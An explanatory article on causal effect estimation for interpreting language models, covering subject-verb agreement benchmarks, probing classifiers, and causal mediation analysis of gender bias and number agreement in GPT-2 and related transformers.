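# Causal effect estimation for interpreting language models: syntactic agreement and interventions on representations and weights

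## Background: behavioural tests, probes and causal effects

Causal effect estimation is a way to explain a language model's behaviour by experiment. A researcher changes one thing, such as a word in the input or a number inside the network, runs the rest of the computation, and measures how much the output changes. The approach is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its vocabulary comes from medicine and the social sciences, where researchers have long had to separate the effects of a treatment from what merely happens alongside it. One standard test case is subject-verb agreement in English, which is convenient because the right answer is seldom in doubt and linguists already knew which sentences make it hard.

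### How a prefix becomes a probability

Given a stretch of text, the prefix, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The software first cuts the prefix into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. A stack of layers then revises those vectors, one layer after another. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, part of the revision is attention: components called attention heads carry information from the vectors of earlier words into the vector of a later one. At the top of the stack the model computes a score s(w) for each word w in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

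p(w | prefix) = exp(s(w)) / Σᵥ exp(s(v))

The relative probability of two words depends only on the difference between their scores. If "is" scores 3 higher than "are", it is e³ (about 20) times as probable.

This computation uses weights and activations. Weights are the learned parameters, which stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a given input, so they differ from one prefix to the next. The vector of activations for one word at one layer is that word's representation there, and each coordinate of the vector is a neuron. "Component" is a loose term for any part that a researcher can single out and change, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) mainly studies GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released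 in 2019. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of 768 neurons, or 9,216 neurons per word, and the largest has 48 layers of 1,600, or 76,800 per word.

### Scoring a model on agreement

In "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins", the verb must be singular because its subject, "key", is singular. The plural noun "cabinets" is closer to the verb. A noun in this position is called an attractor, and it can lead both people and language models to give the verb the wrong number. Finlayson and colleagues use the sentence to distinguish a model that matches the verb to the most recent noun, which would choose "are", from one that follows the structure of the sentence, which would choose "is".

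Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested subject-verb agreement by giving a model a prefix such as "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are". They counted the item as correct if p(are) > p(is). The two continuations form a minimal pair because they differ in one controlled feature. This is a behavioural test because it uses only the model's outputs.

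Linzen and colleagues took their sentences from Wikipedia, and most were easy. A network trained specifically to predict the verb's number erred on fewer than 5 percent of them, even though its only input was the nouns before the verb. Their language model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that processes one word at a time and carries a running state forward. It erred on 6.78 percent of all sentences, but on 32.6 percent of a sample of sentences with one attractor. A Google model with about a billion parameters, then the state of the art, erred on 28.5 percent of that sample.

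Hard sentences are rare in ordinary text, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences instead of single verbs, so the test also covers errors that can't be detected from a single word. People recruited online picked the more acceptable sentence from the same pairs, where guessing would score 50 percent.

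| Example | LSTM | Model of five-word sequences | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author laughs/laugh | 94% | 79% | 96% |
| The farmer near the parents smiles/smile | 57% | 50% | 85% |
| The farmer that the parents love swims/swim | 50% | 50% | 85% |

Two formulas summarise such results. Write s⁺ for the grammatical member of a pair, s⁻ for the ungrammatical one and N for the number of pairs. Then

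accuracy = (number of pairs with p(s⁺) > p(s⁻)) / N

margin = (1/N) Σ [ln p(s⁺) − ln p(s⁻)]

Accuracy registers only which sentence wins. The margin registers by how much.

Current models score close to the maximum on English agreement tests. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 128,000 agreement pairs in 101 languages, built from annotated corpora. The largest Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models in its comparison scored between 96 and 99.5 percent on the English pairs. Across languages, though, an attractor (an intervening noun whose number differs from the subject's) still reduced the margin by which the two best models preferred the grammatical sentence, while an intervening noun with the subject's number increased it. Distance between subject and verb had no harmful effect by itself.

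Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, measured verb surprisal, −log₂ p, in eleven transformers of up to 4 billion parameters, using sentences like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was designed". Grammatical verbs averaged 5.5 bits and ungrammatical ones 11.3, a gap that corresponds to a factor of about 56 in probability. After a singular subject, a plural attractor lowered the ungrammatical verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits, making the verb roughly five times as probable. Human readers show the same pattern in these sentences. In sentences with relative clauses, the models disagreed with one another, and none of them reproduced the human pattern.

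Scores also depend on the prompt. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews two studies that seem to conflict. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested whether models got the inner verb, "holds", right in sentences like "The keys that the man holds are for his car". GPT-2 and RoBERTa were almost perfect, but fell below chance when "near the cabinet" separated "man" from "holds". Lampinen (2024) objected that human participants in such experiments get instructions, while the models had received none. He gave two versions of Chinchilla, a larger model, two example sentences before the test. The smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost every nested construction. Chinchilla's size may explain some of the contrast with GPT-2, but eight examples raised both versions' scores further, so the prompt must matter too.

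A score of this kind doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) illustrates this with small open models (14 to 410 million parameters) saved at points throughout training. Early on, the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are" whatever the subject, because "is" is the more frequent word. This is enough to score perfectly on singular subjects. Around training steps 128 to 512, the models began to match the verb to the nearest noun. Accuracy rose for plural subjects, except where a singular attractor intervened, and dropped for singular subjects with a plural attractor. All conditions improved together only after that. The average across conditions hid most of these changes.

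Careful design can rule out some shortcuts. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) taught a pair of invented nouns to two Qwen3-VL models, which process images as well as text. The only clue to number was whether a picture showed one creature or several; the captions were otherwise identical. Agreement with the new nouns stayed above chance with up to three attractors, though it worsened with each one. The models cannot have learned this from seeing the new nouns next to "is" or "are". But behavioural results like this don't show which components carry the information from the noun to the verb.

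### What a probe shows

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's representations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes f_l(x) for the representation of input x at layer l, and g for the probe that maps it to a predicted property z. For agreement, x might be "The key to the cabinets", f_l(x) the representation of its last word, and z the subject's number, singular or plural. The researcher freezes the model, collects representations for many labelled prefixes, trains g on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest.

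A probe's accuracy means little alone, a point Belinkov illustrates with a score of 87.8 percent. A probe can do well on representations from a network with random weights, and it can memorise its training words. As a check, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. They called the difference selectivity. It tends to be high for linear probes and low for more flexible ones.

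Even with better controls, a probe can show that a representation contains information about number without showing that the model uses it to choose a verb, because the probe is trained separately and its score does not depend on the model's predictions. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to read the property from the models' representations. The paper concludes that models can encode such properties incidentally.

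A probe can also make errors that the model does not. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in sentences with a single prepositional phrase, a probe for sentence structure tends to attach the verb to both the subject and the attractor. Current models rarely choose the wrong verb in such simple sentences, so an error by the probe is weak evidence of an error by the model.

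### Confounding and the average treatment effect

Correlation can mislead someone who wants to know whether a plural noun just before the verb raises the probability of "are". Suppose they collect 200 natural prefixes and, for each one, record p(are) as a share of p(are) + p(is). The numbers below are invented.

| Subject | Nearest noun | Prefixes | Share of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural | plural | 80 | 0.95 |
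| singular | plural | 20 | 0.15 |
| plural | singular | 20 | 0.85 |
| singular | singular | 80 | 0.05 |

Where the nearest noun is plural, the average share is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.79. Where it is singular, the average is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.21. The observed difference is therefore 0.58, but changing the nearest noun while keeping the subject's number fixed moves the share by only 0.10. The rest of the difference comes from the subject, which in this collection usually has the same number as the nearest noun, because a writer who mentions several keys tends to mention several cabinets too.

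The subject's number is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so that the two correlate beyond any effect of one on the other. The remedy is an intervention: set the cause to a chosen value and let everything downstream follow. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, write this with the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a cause T that is either present (1) or absent (0) and an outcome Y, the average treatment effect is

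ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

where E stands for the average. The observed difference is E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0], without the "do". In the example, making the nearest noun plural in all 200 prefixes gives an average of (0.95 + 0.15)/2 = 0.55, and making it singular gives (0.85 + 0.05)/2 = 0.45. The average treatment effect is 0.10.

In medicine, the second calculation is impossible for a single patient, who either took the drug or did not. Doctors instead compare groups and randomise who gets the treatment, so that confounders even out. Researchers can avoid this with a language model because its weights do not change between runs. They can run the same prefix once with "cabinets" and once with "cabinet". The second version is a counterfactual, an input that differs from the original in one chosen respect. Subtracting one result from the other gives the effect for that prefix.

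The average effect depends on which inputs are included. In von der Malsburg and Padó's surprisal experiment, an attractor made the wrong verb 2.4 bits less surprising after a singular subject but only about 0.4 bits less surprising after a plural one, so a single average would describe neither case accurately.

Swapping "cabinets" for "cabinet" is a clean edit, but many interesting causes cannot be changed so cleanly. Feder and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels news articles as positive or negative, and ask whether its predictions depend on the politician in the article or on the adjectives around the name. The two are confounded because a hostile columnist chooses both whom to write about and which adjectives to use. A researcher cannot simply put a different politician in the same article, because the choice of politician also shapes the topics, the other people in the story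 and much of the wording. Deleting the name is not enough either, because a classifier could probably still infer whom the article is about.

The same problem arises when the cause is a concept, a property of a text that people can name but that no particular word contains. Writing counterfactual articles by hand is slow, and Feder and colleagues judged in 2021 that text generators could not yet do it well enough. Today's models write far better, but a fluent rewrite about another politician may still change the tone, and then the comparison measures the effect of both changes. Feder and colleagues instead left the text alone and altered the model's representation of it, to remove the concept while keeping the others. Researchers who use this method have to show that the altered representation lost that concept and little else.

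### Where to intervene

The easiest intervention is to change a word in the input and rerun the model. This measures the word's total effect, meaning its effect through all paths in the network combined.

To find out which routes through the model carry the subject's effect, a researcher can keep the input fixed and change an activation. The new value usually comes from another run. For example, the researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet", stores the value of one neuron, and inserts it while the model processes "The key to the cabinet". If the probability of "are" rises, that neuron is a mediator, meaning that part of the subject's effect passes through it. The indirect effect is how much passes through the neuron, and the direct effect, a separate quantity, is how much bypasses it.

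An intervention can also target information spread over many neurons, for example by removing the part of a representation that distinguishes singular from plural. Studdiford and Misra used a linear probe for number to intervene on the models. They added the probe's weights to the models' activations with a positive or negative sign, which shifted the verb probabilities. A method that searched directly for the direction with the largest effect on the output shifted them further. The directions they found with ordinary nouns also worked on the invented nouns, which the models learned only later.

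Finally, a researcher can change the weights. Unlike a change to an activation, which lasts for a single run, this affects every input the model processes afterwards, including untested ones.

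## Gender bias in GPT-2: measuring which components carry an effect

Causal mediation analysis separates direct from indirect effects. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They used gender bias as their test case, looking for the neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 that make "she" more probable than "he" after "The nurse said that". Finlayson and colleagues later adapted the design to subject-verb agreement.

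### The drug and the aspirin

Vig and colleagues explain the method with an example from Pearl. A drug treats a disease but gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. An ordinary trial measures the drug's total effect, including the effect of the extra aspirin. To isolate the direct effect, doctors would have to give patients the drug but limit each to the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. To isolate the indirect effect, doctors would have to withhold the drug but give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. Researchers can run both experiments on a language model, although doctors can't run them on real patients.

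In the model, a word in the prefix corresponds to the drug and a neuron corresponds to the aspirin. The outcome has to be a number, and Vig and colleagues used a ratio. For a prefix u,

y(u) = p(anti-stereotypical continuation | u) / p(stereotypical continuation | u)

After "The nurse said that", the stereotypical continuation is "she" and the anti-stereotypical one is "he". A ratio below 1 means the model favours the stereotype. In the paper's example, "he" has a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, so y = 3.1/22.4 ≈ 0.14. The intervention replaces "nurse" with "man". After "The man said that", "he" has 31.5 percent and "she" 2.4 percent, so y ≈ 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

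TE = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

An unbiased model would still have a positive total effect. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" should still favour "he" after "man", and with the figures above its total effect would be 13.1/1 − 1, or about 12. The total effect therefore combines a stereotype about nurses with a correct understanding of the word "man".

To define the other two effects, let 0 stand for the original prefix ("nurse") and 1 for the changed one ("man"). Write y(1, z₀) for the ratio when the model processes the changed prefix while the mediator z keeps its value from the original run, and likewise for the other combinations. Then, for one prefix,

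TE = y(1, z₁) / y(0, z₀) − 1

NDE = y(1, z₀) / y(0, z₀) − 1

NIE = y(0, z₁) / y(0, z₀) − 1

NDE is the natural direct effect and NIE the natural indirect effect. "Natural" means that the mediator takes the value it had in one of the two actual runs for that prefix, instead of a constant chosen by the researcher. The effects reported for a model are averages over all prefixes.

### Intervening on a neuron and on an attention head

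Measuring one neuron's indirect effect takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and compute the ratio.
2. Run it on "The man said that" and store the neuron's activation at the word "man".
3. Run "The nurse said that" again, but set the same neuron at the word "nurse" to the stored value. Let the rest of the network compute from there, and compare the new ratio with the first.

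If the last run gave "he" 4 percent and "she" 20 percent (invented numbers), the ratio would be 0.04/0.20 = 0.20, and the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.20/0.138 − 1 ≈ 0.45. To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs "The man said that" with the neuron held at its "nurse" value. The same procedure works for a group of neurons at once.

Attention heads move information between words, so Vig and colleagues tested them on sentences in which the model has to connect a pronoun to a noun. One prefix is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which continues more naturally with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse and with "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The ratio y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", and the intervention changes "she" to "he".

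At the pronoun, each head's attention weights determine how much information it takes from each word of the prefix. (Despite their name, attention weights are activations, not learned parameters.) To measure a head's indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept "she" in the prefix but gave the head the attention weights it had computed for "he". If the head then takes more information from "farmer" and less from "nurse", "was screaming" should become more probable.

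### Total effects by model size

For the neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates, such as "The ___ said that" and "The ___ was promoted because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prefixes. For the attention experiments, they adapted sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two collections designed to test whether software resolves pronouns by stereotype. These sets are much smaller, with 160 usable sentences in the part of Winobias they mainly used and 44 in Winogender.

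| Model | Parameters | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117M | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82M | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558M | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

A control with the same architecture as GPT-2 small but random weights shows almost no effect on the professions, which is convincing evidence that the effect comes from training.

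The evidence that bias grows with size is weaker. Winobias shows a fairly clear increase, but Winogender levels off at the medium model, and the professions show no steady trend. Vig and colleagues also filtered the Winobias and Winogender data, dropping every sentence with a negative total effect and then the lowest quarter of the rest. Without the filter, the Winobias effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12 in GPT-2 small and from 0.12 to 0.01 in the distilled model, although the increase with size remains.

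The average across professions also combines groups with very different effects. In GPT-2 small, the total effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. Vig and colleagues suggest that the female professions on the list are more strongly stereotyped.

### Few heads, early neurons

Most attention heads had little or no indirect effect on the Winobias sentences. To see how many heads it takes to match the effect of intervening on all of them, Vig and colleagues selected heads greedily, starting with the one that had the largest effect and repeatedly adding whichever head increased the group's effect most. In GPT-2 small, 10 of the 144 heads were enough. The first six selected came from layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the network.

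The effect was also concentrated in a small share of neurons, but in a different part of the model. About 4 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 small were enough to match the full effect, and 57 percent of those were in the word embeddings (the vectors the model looks up before the first layer) or in the first layer.

The effect is concentrated in early layers partly because the intervention changes activations only at the profession word. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so it must produce the total effect. In later layers, attention has already carried some of the information to "said" and "that", where the intervention does not reach. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compares 1,034 pairs of prompts that differ in gender-associated wording, and its results call for similar caution. Replacing activations in the early layers shifted the model's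 output most, but a replacement there also has the most layers left to act through.

The location of the important heads also depends on the task. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, looked for heads in GPT-2 small using the profession sentences instead of Winobias. Three search methods, including mediation analysis, found heads mostly in the last layers, and five heads were in the top ten of all three. Chintam and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier result to the dataset, but the interventions also differed, since they replaced each head's output and Vig and colleagues replaced only its attention weights. Neither study identified the heads responsible for gender bias in GPT-2 in general.

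### Whether direct and indirect effects add up to the total

Vig and colleagues reported that, for attention heads, the total effect roughly equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. They found this surprising, because only linear models guarantee it. From the definitions, the sum is exact for a given prefix if

y(1, z₁) − y(1, z₀) = y(0, z₁) − y(0, z₀)

In words, switching the mediator must change the ratio by the same amount whichever pronoun is in the prefix. Vig and colleagues computed both sides of the equation for every head and every Winobias example, after dividing by y(0, z₀). The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78, so the condition held well on average but not in every case. The neuron experiments cannot test the claim for all neurons together, because replacing all of them is equivalent to replacing the word. The indirect effect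 then equals the total effect, and the direct effect is zero, by definition.

Pearl had already given an identity that holds for any model, linear or not. It uses differences instead of ratios, and it needs the indirect effect of the reverse change: start from the changed prefix and return only the mediator to its original value. Call this NIE_rev = y(1, z₀) − y(1, z₁). Then

TE = NDE − NIE_rev

y(1, z₁) − y(0, z₀) = [y(1, z₀) − y(0, z₀)] − [y(1, z₀) − y(1, z₁)]

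The two y(1, z₀) terms cancel, leaving the total effect. The identity still holds if every term is divided by y(0, z₀).

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, use this kind of split between direct and indirect effects for models that answer questions about photographs. They change the gender in questions such as "Is there a male nurse in the photo?", run the model on the changed question, and move one layer's activations part of the way back to their original values. They count whatever the layer does not account for as the direct effect, so the two effects always add up to the total. They cannot be read as shares of the total, however, because one can be larger than the total when the other has the opposite sign. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, the indirect effect through a late layer was −0.165, or 111 percent of the total effect of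 −0.148, and a small positive direct effect made up the difference.

### When one component at a time misleads

Interactions between components cause a more serious problem than an inexact sum. Suppose the output depends only on two components, A and B, which are both 0 for the original prefix and both 1 for the changed one.

| Output | Total effect | Indirect effect of A | Indirect effect of B | Returning only A to 0 in the changed run |
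|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If two components combine like an OR gate, switching on either one is enough, so each has an indirect effect of 1 and the two add up to 2, twice the total effect. If they combine like an AND gate, neither has an effect by itself, so a search that tests one component at a time would miss both, even though together they carry the whole effect.

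The last column is Pearl's reverse effect. It shows A's role in the AND case, because removing A from the changed run destroys the output, but does not show it in the OR case, where B is a backup. A researcher who tests both directions can tell the cases apart. Pearl's identity holds in both cases. With A as the mediator, the direct effect is 1 for OR and 0 for AND, so the total effect is 1 − 0 = 1 for OR and 0 − (−1) = 1 for AND.

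On Winobias, the effects of GPT-2's attention heads were almost additive. The sum of their separate effects was within about 11 percent of their joint effect in every model. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons work synergistically.

Some of that apparent synergy comes from measuring effects as ratios. Suppose each of two neurons triples y, regardless of the other. Each has an indirect effect of 2, so their separate effects sum to 4, but together they multiply y by 9, for an effect of 8. Their effects would simply add on a logarithmic scale. For a single prefix, independent factors whose separate effects sum to 4.0 can multiply y by at most e⁴, or about 55. This could explain up to half of the joint effect in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 large, where the separate effects sum to 2.1, the limit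 is about 8, while the joint effect is 96.9. The comparison is rough because averaging over prefixes with very different ratios can also widen the gap.

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched directly for groups of components. Their method gives each component a setting between 0 (its original activation) and 1 (its activation from the changed prefix), then adjusts all the settings together to maximise the effect while pushing each one towards 0 or 1. They used the Winobias sentences to compare the resulting groups with groups of the heads that scored highest individually.

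| Model | Heads selected | Highest-scoring individually | Found by joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10% | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10% | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% | 0.279 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% | 0.415 | 2.747 |

Ranking heads one by one misses almost none of the effect in GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, but most of it in Llama-3.2-1B. The near-additivity that Vig and colleagues found in GPT-2 therefore may not hold in a newer model, even one of similar size.

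### Ratios, probabilities and logits

The neuron results of Yan and colleagues also show a weakness of the ratio. On the professions, a group of at most 15 percent of GPT-2 small's neurons had an effect of 8,655, while replacing the profession with "man" or "woman" has a total effect of about 112. The group leaves out neurons that would have counteracted the effect, and changing it alone puts the network into a state that neither prefix would produce. The ratio grows without limit as the probability of the stereotypical pronoun approaches zero, and the same search in Qwen3-1.7B produced values above ten billion. Values this large are a poor measure of how much the model relies on those neurons in normal use.

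Vig and colleagues used proportional changes because the raw ratios vary enormously between templates. After "man", the model favoured "he" over "she" by a factor of 3 in one template and 55 in another. They also repeated their analyses with other measures. One rescales the two probabilities to sum to one, then takes differences. In the nurse example, the rescaled probability of "he" rises from 12 to 93 percent, which is easier to interpret than a total effect of 93.

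The broad conclusions held under the alternative measures, but the effect sizes changed. Between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, the total effect on Winobias grew by a factor of 4.2 with the original measure, 2.6 with the rescaled difference, and only 1.1 with a measure of distance between the two probability distributions. On Winogender, the rescaled difference fell slightly from the medium model to XL. The indirect effects were also less concentrated under the alternatives, though they were still largest in the same parts of the network.

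When Zhao and colleagues measured the probability of answering "yes", every layer appeared to have the same indirect effect, because the probabilities were so close to their limit that they hardly changed. The difference between the scores before the softmax separated the layers clearly. This difference is the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it grows much more slowly than the ratio and doesn't flatten near a limit as probabilities do.

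### Two genders only

The design assumes one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical pronoun. Vig and colleagues acknowledged this limit and ran another test, replacing the profession with "person" and using "they" as the continuation. Total effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 for the four models from distilled to large. In GPT-2 medium, the effects were spread across the layers instead of concentrated at the start. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. The test has an obvious confounder because "The accountant said that they" may continue with a sentence about several other people, and the probability of "they" does not separate this plural reading from the singular one.

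Later work has done little to close this gap. Zhao and colleagues (2026) still use two genders because their photographs have labels for only those two. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) reports that the bias tests commonly applied to chat models cover binary gender thoroughly but hardly cover gender-diverse people. It also finds that training on human preferences can amplify a model's existing bias against transgender and nonbinary people, which those tests would not detect.

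### What happens inside debiased models

If mediation analysis finds the components that produce a bias, it should also show what debiasing changes. *What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) applied it to GPT-2 small after two kinds of debiasing. The first was further training on text with gendered words swapped, so that "her work" also appeared as "his work". The second used dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training. The total effect fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with swapped text and to 1.86 with dropout. The largest changes in neuron effects were in the embeddings and the first layer.

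Several details make the result hard to interpret. Dropout lowered the total effect but slightly raised the model's score on CrowS-Pairs, a separate test of stereotyped sentences. Training the model to detect toxic comments, without debiasing, cut the total effect to 0.12, a far larger reduction than either debiasing method achieved. That training may have made the model less biased, or it may just have made it worse at predicting pronouns. The original model's overall average of 2.87 is also puzzling because it is lower than the averages for both male professions (3.96) and female professions (30.23), and an ordinary average of the two groups would fall between them.

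Tools such as *BiasEdit* (2025) use a method related to mediation analysis to decide where to edit a model. Chintam and colleagues tested whether the components with large effects are the right ones to change. They retrained only the ten heads that mediation analysis had selected, using text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. This improved the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.5 percent, while retraining ten random heads did not improve it. On Winobias, however, retraining the selected heads improved the score by only 1.4 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for retraining the last four attention layers and 4.6 percent for the whole model. Retraining either set of ten heads harmed general text prediction less than retraining the whole model.

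Zhao and colleagues found an even weaker relationship between a layer's indirect effect and how much weakening that layer reduced measured bias. They weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time and found a correlation of 0.33. Weakening the layer with the second-largest indirect effect produced almost no reduction. Six layers are too few to establish a correlation of that size, and some of the apparent improvements may have come from damage to the model's vision. Still, the experiment does not support choosing targets by indirect effect alone.

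Debiasing can also change a model's answers while leaving its internal treatment of gender largely unchanged. Ding, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *UGID*, trained Llama-3-8B to have nearly the same attention patterns and representations for "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations. They report that restricting attention alone reduced bias in GPT-2 but was much less effective in models with billions of parameters. Restricting both attention and representations lowered the average bias ratio from 7.14 to 0.94, where 1 is neutral. Inserting activations into the heads that had previously driven the bias then barely affected the output.

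In the same paper, Ding and colleagues also trained a version without either internal restriction, keeping only the training term that directly equalised the pronoun probabilities. Its bias ratio was 1.03, at least as close to neutral as the full method's. But the measured difference between its representations for "he" and "she" was 5.22, about the same as in the original model, while the full method reduced it to 0.06. The two versions would therefore appear equally unbiased in a behavioural test on these sentences.

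A similar effect seems to occur in commercial-style training. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes models that represent a florist or nurse of unclear gender as female-associated, yet often answer "male" when forced to choose. The asymmetry was present before the models were trained to follow instructions, and that training amplified it.

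*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (November 2026) extends mediation analysis to this question by exchanging activations between two models instead of two prefixes. The two are the same model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Because they share an architecture, an activation from one can be inserted at the same layer and word position in the other. If activations from the post-trained model reduce the original's bias, then post-training has changed the information those activations carry. If they make no difference, the change must be elsewhere, for example in how later layers use the information.

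## Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet

Subject-verb agreement is in one respect easier to study with mediation analysis than gender bias is. One of the two verb forms is ungrammatical, so a good model should show a large effect. Finlayson and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a transformer carry the subject's number to the verb, and whether the same parts do so in every kind of sentence. Earlier experiments on LSTMs had suggested that the answer might depend on what comes between the subject and the verb.

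### Two ways of tracking number in an LSTM

An LSTM has to keep the subject's number in its state until it reaches the verb. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to read that number from the state of a two-layer LSTM. In sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate when it read the subject, before any attractor had appeared.

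To intervene, the researchers ran the network up to the subject, measured how far the probe's prediction was from the correct grammatical number, and shifted the activations slightly to reduce this error. The network then read the rest of the sentence as usual. It chose the right verb in 85.4 percent of the test sentences, up from 78.1 percent, and in 75.6 percent of the nonsense versions, up from 70.7 percent. The researchers had supplied the right answer, so the network did not get better at grammar by itself. But the experiment shows that the information the probe reads can influence the verb several words later, which a probe's accuracy can't show.

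In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of the same network's 1,300 neurons to zero, one at a time, and repeated the agreement test. Two neurons had large effects, one only for plural subjects and the other only for singular ones. Without neuron 776, accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92 to 48 percent, about what guessing would give. Without neuron 988, accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets the guy" fell from 87 to 54 percent.

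Neither neuron mattered when the verb directly followed the subject. In those sentences, the network could use a more distributed code for the number of the latest noun. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten neurons that behaved this way, and setting all ten to zero hurt performance on the easy sentences more than removing ten random neurons did. The LSTM therefore had one way of tracking number over short distances and another for carrying it past an intervening noun.

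A transformer has no running state to preserve, and its attention heads can retrieve information from the subject at any distance, so it has no obvious need for a separate mechanism to store that information across long distances.

### Six sentence structures

Finlayson and colleagues took templates from Lakretz and colleagues, added vocabulary and wrote new templates with relative clauses. They generated the sentences instead of collecting them so that a model could less easily rely on word pairs from its training data.

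| Structure | Prompt | Right / wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete | confuses / confuse |
| Within a relative clause | The friend (that) the lawyers | like / likes |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently | admire / admires |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately | avoids / avoid |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars | approves / approve |
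| Across a relative clause | The farmer (that) the parents love | confuses / confuse |

In the first two structures, the verb comes directly after its subject. The second also has an attractor, "friend", but it comes before the relative clause's subject, "lawyers". In the last two, an attractor comes between the subject and verb. The adverbs also separate the subject from the verb, but without adding a noun.

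The researchers sampled 300 prompts for each structure. They ran them through five sizes of GPT-2, from the distilled version with 6 layers to GPT-2 XL with 48, and through two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Transformer-XL also predicts text from left to right but can use much more of the earlier text. XLNet was trained to predict words in many different orders, although in these tests it processed the prompts from left to right.

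The paper's swap-number intervention switches the subject between singular and plural and leaves everything else unchanged. For example, "The mother behind the cars" becomes "The mothers behind the cars", so the correct verb changes from "approves" to "approve".

### The total effect of swapping the subject

For each version of a prompt, divide the probability of the wrong verb by the probability of the right one:

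y_sg = p(confuse | The athlete) / p(confuses | The athlete)

y_pl = p(confuses | The athletes) / p(confuse | The athletes)

A value below 1 means that the model prefers the right verb. As in the gender experiments, the total effect is the proportional change in a single ratio when the input changes. Starting from "The athlete", that ratio is y_sg. After the swap it still has "confuse" on top, but "confuse" is now the right verb, so its value is 1/y_pl. Therefore

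TE = (1/y_pl) / y_sg − 1 = 1 / (y_sg × y_pl) − 1

Suppose the wrong verb is 0.02 times as probable as the right one after "The athlete" and 0.01 times as probable after "The athletes" (invented numbers). Then TE = 1/(0.02 × 0.01) − 1 = 4,999. Starting from the plural sentence gives the same result because the formula is symmetric.

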